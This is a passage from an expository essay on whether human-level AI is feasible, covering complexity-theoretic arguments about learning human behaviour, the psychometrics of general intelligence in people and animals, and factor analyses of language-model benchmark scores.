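This effect doesn't cancel the evidence from other species. People could have evolved whether or not octopuses were clever, so our existence doesn't guarantee that they are. In slides on the same subject, Shulman argues that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. The hard step could still lie between animals like these and people, or it could lie further back if the ancestor happened to have a nervous system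 that was unusually easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the biological evidence rules out many ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve. It should therefore raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, although intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve.

### Makeism

Most developers now train their systems on data instead of evolving them. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that such training cannot produce human-like cognition in any realistic amount of time.

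Van Rooij and colleagues value computationalism as a tool for building theories in psychology, but they object to the inference that people can therefore build cognition in a computer. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and that within a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Van Rooij and colleagues call this outlook *makeism*. Makeists also believe that building cognition is enough to explain it, and some add that nobody can explain it without building it. The paper quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line "possible in principle bakes no bread" to make the point that even if cognition is a computation, it could be one that nobody is able to reconstruct.

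### The AI-by-Learning problem

To show that the reconstruction is infeasible, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows of a situation *s* paired with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They come from a probability distribution D, which fixes how often each pair turns up. Strings of zeros and ones describe the situations, and *n* is the length of the longest description. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation *s*. The problem is then:

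- **Given:** a whole number K and a way of drawing examples from D.
- **Task:** find a program, no longer than K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*), where *s* is a situation drawn from D.

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour by guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Ingenia's program must beat guessing by a margin of at least ε(*n*), and Ingenia must find such a program with probability at least δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) may be small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

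The threshold is very low, and it is an average weighted toward common situations. A program that handled every ordinary culture plate could easily meet it, even if it failed on every unusual one.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this problem is *intractable*. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. More exactly, they claim that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means roughly that a tractable method for it would also give tractable methods for a huge family of problems with no known tractable method. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

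The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples that each consist of a string *x* of *n* bits and a single bit *y*, together with a size limit *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program no longer than *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
- No program that short predicts *y* with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. For large *n*, this is practically the same as tossing a coin.

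Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which case is true is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart. Failing to find a pattern doesn't show that there isn't one, and the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length.

Now suppose that Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, and set K equal to *k*.
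2. Run Ingenia's method many times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Keep the program that does best. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method should eventually find a program that beats chance. Otherwise, no program of the permitted length can beat chance. The procedure would therefore be a tractable way to tell whether a perfect program exists. That problem has no tractable solution, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

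Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They say the same of separate capacities such as reasoning, problem-solving and perception, which they regard as equally open-ended. Noticing and investigating surprises would presumably be included. They also reject modelling such capacities one at a time and then joining them up, because doing all of that tractably would solve the same intractable problem. In their view, people who find a system very human-like haven't tested it critically enough.

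### What the proof leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in this proof: D changes meaning halfway through. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. When they use Ingenia's method to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. But a method that learns from examples of human behaviour might fail on arbitrary strings of bits. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

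Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. If we replace "human-like cognition" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, every step still follows, yet researchers had trained a network to classify those pictures by 2012. The argument would even imply that no system can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

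The argument confuses the worst case with a particular case. For example, it is NP-hard in general to determine whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true, but there is a fast method for formulas whose clauses contain only two terms each. Anyone who claims that a particular formula is hard therefore has to look at that formula. Human behaviour likewise has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images.

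A learning method can exploit such structure if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. No method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but one may be far better on a particular kind of problem. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so what they learn about an edge in one corner helps them everywhere else. Nobody knows whether engineers can find a similarly good bias for human behaviour. Children learn to behave like people, which suggests that the human brain has a suitable one, but evolution put it there, and how hard it was to find remains an open question.

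Defenders of the proof could try to show that part of human behaviour is unlearnable. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small secret number into a long string of digits. Their output is easy to produce, but a learning system can only treat it as random noise. A person could run such a program with pencil and paper, producing digits that nobody could learn to predict from the output alone. Guerzhoy replies that including the person's working in the data might make the task learnable. Without it, failure to learn the task isn't very interesting, since we don't expect an intelligent person to guess somebody else's secret code either.

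The proof does show that, if NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, every tractable learning method fails to learn some distribution that a computer can easily sample. Researchers have known roughly this since the 1980s. It's a good answer to anyone who thinks machine learning is guaranteed to succeed at everything, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. But without a proof that it isn't, there is no reason to assume in advance that a system that does well on a test must be a decoy.

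Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. Van Rooij's group doesn't appear to have answered it directly. In a later paper on psychology, van Rooij repeats the claim about decoys and cites the 2024 proof for it. An article from Radboud University about her later work with Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. The comparison is a fair objection to the makeist idea that building something is enough to explain it. It doesn't limit what a machine can do, because a sailor can use a good tide table to predict the tides without knowing their cause.

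### If language users were too hard to produce

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the reason they give for thinking that language models cannot produce language at a human level:

- The task is uncomputable, as Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem implies.
- A computer could do the task, but not in a practical amount of time.
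- A practical program for the task exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues belongs here.
- Language models can't represent such a program, however much data they have.
- Producing language isn't a computational process at all.

Many of the arguments are about learning. In 2020, for example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller found that the language model GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, was doing simple sums that same year. Guerzhoy reads their argument as a prediction about what models can learn from text, and on that reading it was wrong. Other predictions of this kind may be correct, but they also need testing.

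Guerzhoy also turns the intractability arguments against their proponents. A physical process on Earth produced people. If P ≠ NP implies that no physical process can tractably produce organisms with human-level language, then either P = NP or the appearance of people was an exponentially unlikely event. Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP, as a minority of computer scientists do, than to believe in such an event. He mentions that a selection effect might explain it, but he still counts the improbability against the sceptic.

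Whether he should do so depends on the size of the universe and on the rule for reasoning about observers. Suppose the chance of language users evolving is 1 in 10³⁰ for each planet with life. If there are 10²⁰ such planets, the chance that language users evolve on any of them is 1 in 10¹⁰, and our existence is strong evidence against the sceptic. If there are 10⁴⁰, we should expect language users on about 10¹⁰ of them. Under self-sampling, our existence is then no evidence against the sceptic, just as it isn't surprising that somebody wins a lottery with enough players. Under self-indication, Guerzhoy's point still holds. The octopuses and crows don't settle the question, because they lack human language and the hard step might be the one that led to it.

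Guerzhoy's choice between P = NP and a freak event also leaves out a possibility suggested by his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues. Intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows as problems get larger, whereas evolution had to produce language users only once, on one planet. That task may have taken a vast amount of computation, but no more than evolution could perform with some 10²⁵ neurons at any time and hundreds of millions of years. In that case, our existence requires neither a freak event nor P = NP. Engineers would still lack the computing power to repeat the search, so they would need shortcuts, and the most obvious one is to use the text that people have written. We can find out how much of human ability a machine can learn from that text only by training machines and testing them.

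## Whether abilities go together in people and animals

No set of tests could cover everything people can do, so anyone testing a machine has to judge its untested abilities from the tested ones. Psychologists have measured how well one ability predicts another in people, but they have disagreed for more than a century about why it does. The reason matters because it may not apply to a machine, in which case the machine's tested abilities might not predict its untested ones.

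### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of children at an English village school and boys at an exclusive preparatory school. He tested how well they could tell apart two similar musical notes, weights or shades, and compared the results with their school marks and their teachers' opinions of them. In the village he also asked the oldest girl in one group to rank the others for common sense outside school.

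He then calculated how strongly each pair of rankings correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that those who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. At the preparatory school, he found these correlations:

| | French | English | Maths | Telling notes apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
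| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Telling notes apart | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Some come from only 22 boys, but later researchers found the same pattern in far larger groups. The pattern is only a tendency. The best musician in the school, for example, was far from the top in his lessons.

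Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all depend, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". He deliberately left open what this function was.

### The one-factor model

Psychologists now call Spearman's common function the *general factor*, or *g*. In his model, a person's score on test *j* has two parts:

score on test *j* = (loading of test *j* × *g*) + remainder

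In this model, each person has a value of *g*, and each test has a loading, which measures how strongly scores on it depend on *g*. The remainder covers everything specific to that test, including luck. Scores and *g* are in standard deviations above or below the average, and the model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to *g* and to one another. Two tests therefore correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that *g* accounts for, which is 64% for the first test and 36% for the second.

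We can test the model on Spearman's own figures. After allowing for measurement error, he put the loading of French at 0.92 and that of maths at 0.86, so the two should correlate at 0.79, the product of the loadings. The table gives 0.67, but errors in the rankings lower a correlation, and correcting for them by his method raises it to 0.78. The model fits classics and French less well, implying a correlation of 0.91 when the corrected figure is 0.97, perhaps because Latin and French lessons share something extra, such as translation.

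### How strong the pattern is

Almost nobody disputes the pattern itself. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik report in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in human test scores, though other researchers say about half. They credit its wide acceptance to John Carroll's 1993 analysis of more than 460 data sets. They also report that *g* predicts success at school and work, and even health, better than specific abilities do on their own.

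In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham tested whether *g* appears only in Western societies. They collected test results from 97 samples, totalling 50,103 people, in countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. In 71 samples, the analysis immediately produced a single general factor. In another 23, it first produced several factors, which themselves shared a general factor. Only three samples showed no *g*. These results are described in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), an article by one of the two researchers on the website of Riot IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests.

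The pattern is common, but it is too weak to support inferring one ability from others. If *g* accounts for 40% of the variation, two typical tests correlate at about 0.4. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and someone scores two standard deviations above average on one test, which puts her in roughly the top 2%. We would expect her to score 0.8 standard deviations above average on another test, but about one in five people like her will be below average on it. If she scores that highly on two tests, the chance that she is below average on a third is still about one in ten. So for abilities like these, it isn't true that people who can do A and B can nearly always do C.

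### Correlations without a single capacity

The correlations behind *g* don't require a mental power that some people have more of than others. Godfrey Thomson realised this as early as 1914, as Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) recount in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*.

Scores on different mental tests can all be positively correlated even if there is no general capacity behind them. Suppose the mind has no general capacity, only 100 small elements, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to her strength in any other. Each test draws on 50 elements chosen at random, and her score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests will share about 25 elements, because about half of the first test's 50 will also be among the second's. Only these shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, so the correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. Every pair of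 tests will therefore probably show a positive correlation.

Thomson's model can also reproduce the earlier example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6. If one test draws on 64 of the elements and the other on 36, they will share about 23. Dividing that by the square root of 64 × 36, which is 48, gives a correlation of 0.48. In general, a test that draws on a given fraction of the elements behaves as if it had a loading equal to the square root of that fraction. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two models in detail and concludes that they are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

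Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson never claimed it was an accurate picture of the mind. That is a reasonable defence of Spearman's statistics, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to extend them to machines. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether Spearman's picture or Thomson's is right. If Spearman's is right, a machine that got its high scores from the same single capacity should do well at everything else that depends on it. If Thomson's is right, a machine could have all the elements needed for a calculus exam but lack most of those needed for stacking blocks.

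In another explanation, abilities start out separate and help one another to grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed this in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) and called it *mutualism*. A child who knows more words finds reading easier, for example, and reading teaches her more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. If a child's limits are 8 for reading and 4 for vocabulary, she ends up at 9.6 and 6.4:

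- reading: 8 + ¼ × 6.4 = 9.6
- vocabulary: 4 + ¼ × 9.6 = 6.4

Her good reading has improved her vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally among children and are unrelated, the final levels will still correlate at about 0.47.

If mutualism is true, we might expect the general factor to become stronger as children grow up, because their abilities have more time to influence one another. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this on data from 5,200 people aged from two and a half to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to the age of about ten, but much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in how many tests each age group took. This counts against mutualism, though the study had important limitations.

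Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third explanation, *process overlap theory*, in 2016. In this theory, any test requires processes specific to its content, such as knowing words or mentally rotating shapes. It also requires executive processes, which direct attention and keep relevant information in mind. Different tests draw on overlapping sets of executive processes, and do so more often than they draw on any one specific process, so scores correlate even between tests with very different content. Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores on this basis without a single general ability, and a model with a general factor still fitted the results.

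On this view, an IQ score is an index of specific abilities (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). It is a useful summary of those abilities but doesn't cause them, just as a price index summarizes the prices of bread, rent and fuel without causing them. Some evidence supports the role this view gives executive processes. Burkart and colleagues report that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, correlates with *g* at 0.72 on average.

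If process overlap theory is right, abilities go together in people partly because hard tasks of every kind use the same limited attention and memory. A computer can store a million digits without error, so it may lack one of the limits that produce this pattern in people. Its pattern of strengths and weaknesses could then be quite different from ours.

### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

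All these correlations describe how people differ from one another. They don't directly describe what happens in anyone's head, a distinction that the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues have stressed. A correlation across people can even be the opposite of the correlation within each person. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but any one of them makes more mistakes when she speeds up.

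If everyone in a group had the same abilities, their scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations from which to calculate *g*, even though each person could still reason. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* likewise describes *g* as a feature of the population sampled rather than a measure of how general any individual's abilities are.

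Correlations between abilities in people don't show that the same abilities go together in a new kind of system. In people, skill at arithmetic goes with a large vocabulary, but a pocket calculator gets every sum right and has no vocabulary. The correlation was found in people, who got good at sums by having human brains and going to school, so it can't be applied to a calculator. To learn whether abilities go together in language models, researchers have to analyse the scores of language models, as some have done.

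*g* may be more than a statistical summary. Burkart and colleagues cite evidence that it has a genetic basis and correlates with brain size and with how efficiently the brain processes information. Some mechanism in the brain may well explain much of it. In that case, an inference from people to a machine depends on whether the machine has that mechanism, or another with the same effects, and we can't learn that from human test scores.

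The table also doesn't cover abilities that practically everyone has. An employer who assumes that a chemistry graduate can recognise a cracked beaker is relying on the fact that nearly everybody can, not on a correlation between chemistry marks and eyesight. An ability that hardly varies can hardly correlate with anything, so studies of *g* leave out much of common sense. Slagle's calculus program lacked these common abilities. Most people have them because they have human bodies and brains and grew up among physical objects and other people, none of which need be true of a machine that passes an exam.

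The same distinction helps in assessing a popular alternative to *g*, the psychologist Howard Gardner's 1983 theory that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical and spatial ones. The main objection is that scores on tests of most of these abilities correlate positively. Even in Spearman's small sample, music correlated at 0.51 with maths and at 0.63 with classics. Gardner also drew on cases of brain damage in which a person loses one ability and keeps others. These cases don't refute the correlations, but they do show that when two abilities correlate across a population, one can still exist without the other in a single brain. We should therefore be slow to assume that abilities found together in people must occur together in a machine.

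### Training one ability to improve others

If several abilities depend on one shared capacity, improving that capacity should improve them all. Experimenters can look for this by training people on one task and testing them on another. *Transfer* is improvement on one task caused by learning another. It is near transfer if the tasks are alike, such as two memory exercises, and far transfer if they have little in common, such as chess and reading.

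Chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than other people. But this doesn't show that chess or music made them more intelligent, since intelligent people may be more likely to take up these activities and persist with them. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) therefore pooled the results of experiments in which some people received training and others didn't. Two of their three meta-analyses covered children who learned chess or music, and the third covered exercises for working memory.

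Training in chess and music seemed at first to improve other abilities. *Your move*, a study of chess and school mathematics, describes a meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet of 24 studies, with 2,788 young people who were taught chess and 2,433 who weren't. On average, those who learned chess finished 0.34 standard deviations ahead on tests of cognitive and academic ability. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The gain was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in literacy. For music, a meta-analysis of 38 studies with 3,085 participants found a smaller average gain of 0.16.

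However, better experiments found smaller gains. Many studies compared the trained children with others who carried on as usual. Children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher may try harder on the final tests, whatever the activity is. To allow for this, careful experimenters add an *active control group*, which does something else that is new and engaging. According to *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, the effect of music training was around zero in studies that had active controls and assigned children to groups at random.

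Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the chess results. *Your move* takes the average gain as a sign that chess skills transfer to schoolwork. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* argues that almost all the studies were too poorly designed to support any firm conclusion, and that most had no active control group. The second view seems right to me because of the results for music. *Cognitive Training*, a later review in which researchers summarize their own meta-analyses, reports that far transfer from working-memory training, video games and music is close to zero in comparisons with active controls. There are still too few such studies of chess for a reliable average, but those that exist also suggest no far transfer.

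Burkart and colleagues were more hopeful about working memory training. They cited reviews in which some programmes raised general intelligence, but acknowledged that others failed and that people might only be learning better strategies. The later review deserves more weight because it bases its conclusion on comparisons with active control groups.

These results don't refute *g*, because a general capacity could exist without responding to chess lessons. Height, for example, affects how well people play basketball, but practice doesn't make them taller. The results are also consistent with Thomson's model if lessons mostly strengthen elements that only chess uses. They are harder to reconcile with mutualism, in which a gain in one ability should help others, although a course of lessons may be too short to show an effect that builds up over childhood.

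Whichever model is correct, getting better at one demanding activity doesn't usually make people better at unrelated ones. So if a developer trains a machine to play better chess, human experience gives us no reason to expect it to improve at anything else. It might improve anyway, since machines learn differently, but we would need evidence from machines to show that.

### General intelligence in animals

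Other animals are a better guide than people to how well the inference works for a different kind of mind. Animals can do clever-looking things without being clever in general. Burkart and colleagues give the example of a digging wasp that measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. If something interrupts her, she has to start the whole sequence again. Natural selection can also give a species an excellent memory for where it has stored food without improving its memory for anything else.

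Burkart and colleagues define general intelligence in animals as reasoning and flexible behaviour, including the ability to solve new problems. Researchers test for it by giving many members of a species the same set of tasks and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on others. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the results for rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. But they warn that finding a statistical factor isn't enough, because researchers also have to show that it corresponds to reasoning and flexibility. When they wrote, studies of rodents were increasingly showing this, but few studies of primates or birds had tried.

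This caution is sensible because something other than intelligence could produce the correlations. A bold, hungry animal may do better on every task than a timid or well-fed one simply because it keeps trying. Several critics of Burkart and colleagues went further. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, from which we can't infer how an animal's mind works or evolved.

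The correlations are also weak. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 of them and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly 0.185, a single factor would account for 18.5% of the variation in scores, less than half the usual human figure.

Poirier and colleagues warn that a common statistical method can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Principal component analysis combines the test scores into a few new variables, and the first captures as much of the variation as possible. If four tests don't correlate at all, the first component still captures 25% of the variation, because each test contributes a quarter of the total. If the four tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, it captures 39%. A reader who knows that *g* accounts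 for about 40% in people might easily mistake this for the same result.

The percentage of variation captured by the first component can make abilities seem more closely related than they are. In a study of pheasants, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, the first component captured 35% of the variation across four abilities, although the correlations between them ranged only from −0.17 to 0.24. Birds that were better at telling visual patterns apart were, if anything, slightly worse at holding back an impulse.

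Results differ between species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) gave pigeons a set of cognitive tests and reported evidence for a general cognitive structure. Chimpanzees fit the human pattern less neatly than one might expect of such close relatives. *A Modular Mind?* cites a study by Herrmann and colleagues that tested chimpanzees and human children on 15 kinds of physical and social problem. One factor could not account for the differences among the chimpanzees. If abilities don't reliably go together in chimpanzees as they do in people, it would be rash to assume that they do in a language model.

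Curiosity may partly explain whatever pattern animals show. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs' test scores but treated it as only a statistical construct until further checks supported it. One check was whether the factor was related to a dog's tendency to explore and its liking for new things. In various species, animals with more of these traits solve problems more successfully and learn faster. Exploring may make an animal more capable by giving it more chances to learn. But an animal that avoids unfamiliar objects may also fail a test it could have passed, because it never went near the puzzle.

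## Whether abilities go together in AI systems

To find out whether abilities go together in language models, researchers test many models on the same benchmarks and analyse the scores the way Spearman analysed schoolchildren's. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and more consistently than people do. But models can do well across benchmarks for reasons that don't apply to people.

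### Factor analyses of language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023) published an early factor analysis of language models' test scores, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which covered 29 models. The tests correlated at 0.56 on average. They used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables without deciding beforehand which tests depend on which variable, and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that this three-factor model fitted the scores poorly, as Burnell and colleagues had expected with so few language models.

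*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with nearly 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, removed those too similar to others, and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers propose a structure in advance and check whether it fits the scores. They expected to find abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as reasoning about new problems and knowledge of mathematics, but that structure didn't fit. A different structure did fit, with a general factor that influenced every test and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the tests seemed to measure acquired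 knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

More recent models give a similar result. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used principal axis factoring, an exploratory method that analyses only the variation the tests share. A single factor accounted for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

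In people, *g* accounts for about 40% of the variation in mental test scores, so the difference between people and models is large. Someone two standard deviations above average on one typical mental test has about a 1 in 5 chance of being below average on another. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.75 and scores follow a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above average on one has about a 1 in 85 chance of being below average on the other. For benchmarks like these, inferring other abilities from one is therefore much safer for models than for people.

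However, even a large general factor can leave a lot unexplained. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, analysed 3,792 models on six benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks had high loadings on one factor, but the one-factor model fitted badly. A standard measure of misfit was 0.30, and researchers usually accept no more than 0.08. Scores on some benchmarks were more closely related than the factor could explain. For example, models that did unusually well on general knowledge for their overall level also tended to do unusually well on school mathematics.

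He then analysed 1,543 models on six harder benchmarks. One factor accounted for about 94% of the variation in scores on a collection of difficult puzzles, but only 35% on a test of following instructions exactly, such as using a given word a certain number of times. A model's general level could therefore be a good guide to its puzzle score but a poor one to whether it would follow instructions exactly.

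### Computing power as a common cause

Developers use vastly different amounts of computing power to train their models, and most abilities improve with more of it. This can make scores on unrelated skills correlate.

Suppose a developer trains five separate networks, for arithmetic, translation, chess, spelling and geography, and sells them together as one model. The networks share nothing, so training one never affects another. With one unit of computing power, each network scores 20 out of 100 on average, and every tenfold increase adds 10 points. Each score also varies randomly, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer releases many models in equal numbers at four sizes:

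| Computing power | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on every skill | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of these four averages is 125. Random variation adds 5² = 25, for a total of 150. Any two skills therefore correlate at 125/150, or about 0.83, and the first principal component accounts for about 87% of the variation across the five. Yet among models of the same size, the skills don't correlate at all. Giving one model extra training in arithmetic doesn't change its skill at translation.

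In Thomson's account of human abilities, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental elements. These five networks share a budget but have no elements in common.

Kearns tried to separate size from ability in real models, using data on 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles, including ones about detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns first predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and then checked whether the prediction errors still correlated across puzzle sets. The average correlation was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the errors. On this measure, most of the correlation remains after accounting for size.

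Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. An ordinary factor analysis had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the new model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size.

The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near the top and bottom of a test. Rescaling them without taking size into account split the dominant factor in almost the same way, into 41% and 37%, so the rescaling may have caused most of the split.

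The remaining correlation of 0.48 is hard to interpret too. The number of parameters is an imperfect measure of computing power, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text. Some of the 0.48 may come from better training data, which would also improve many skills at once, and some from skills that depend on one another. Scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

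### What rose and fell

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked at how the general factor changed as developers released new models. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had complete results on the five benchmarks he relied on most, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

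Across those 19 models, the first principal component captured 90% of the variation. This is partly because later models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation.

The "fall" in his title refers to this percentage. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component captured 92%. Among those released in the next six months, it captured 77%, even though their average score was higher (80%, compared with 59%). Krakauer attributes the fall to developers starting to specialise, after all of them had relied on larger networks and more data.

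The evidence for this is thin, because each period has only seven models with complete data. Krakauer calculates that seven models with completely unrelated scores would produce a first component explaining more than about 58% of the variance one time in twenty. Both periods exceed that, so the general factor is probably real in each, but a difference of 15 points between two such small groups may be due to chance. The paper also gives a figure of 64% for the period from September 2024, but it comes from four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test it statistically. A second factor didn't pass his significance test in any of the analyses where he could apply it.

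The five separate networks suggest another explanation. Suppose their developer stops selling the two smallest sizes. The average scores are now 40 and 50, with a variance of only 25, so the correlation between any two skills falls from 0.83 to 0.5, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 87% to 60%. The remaining models differ less in computing power, so random variation accounts for more of the differences in their scores, even though the skills are no more specialised than before. Something similar happens when most models approach full marks on a benchmark, because their scores have little room left to differ.

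Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. But the method produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks contribute equally to the first component, removing it makes each model's five remaining scores add up to zero, so a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. If the remaining scores also vary equally, the average correlation must be −0.25, which is very close to his result.

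The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53. Krakauer suggests that the first pair depends on long chains of reasoning and the second on carrying out a procedure.

### Training on one subject and testing others

Researchers can test whether a model's abilities go together because they rely on a shared skill or because they draw on the same training resources. They train the model on one subject and see whether it improves at others. In people, this kind of improvement, called far transfer, is close to zero in careful experiments.

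In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that get better at mathematics also get better in other fields. They first compared more than 20 models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved similarly in other fields. But these models differed in many ways besides their mathematical training, so the researchers also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, using different methods.

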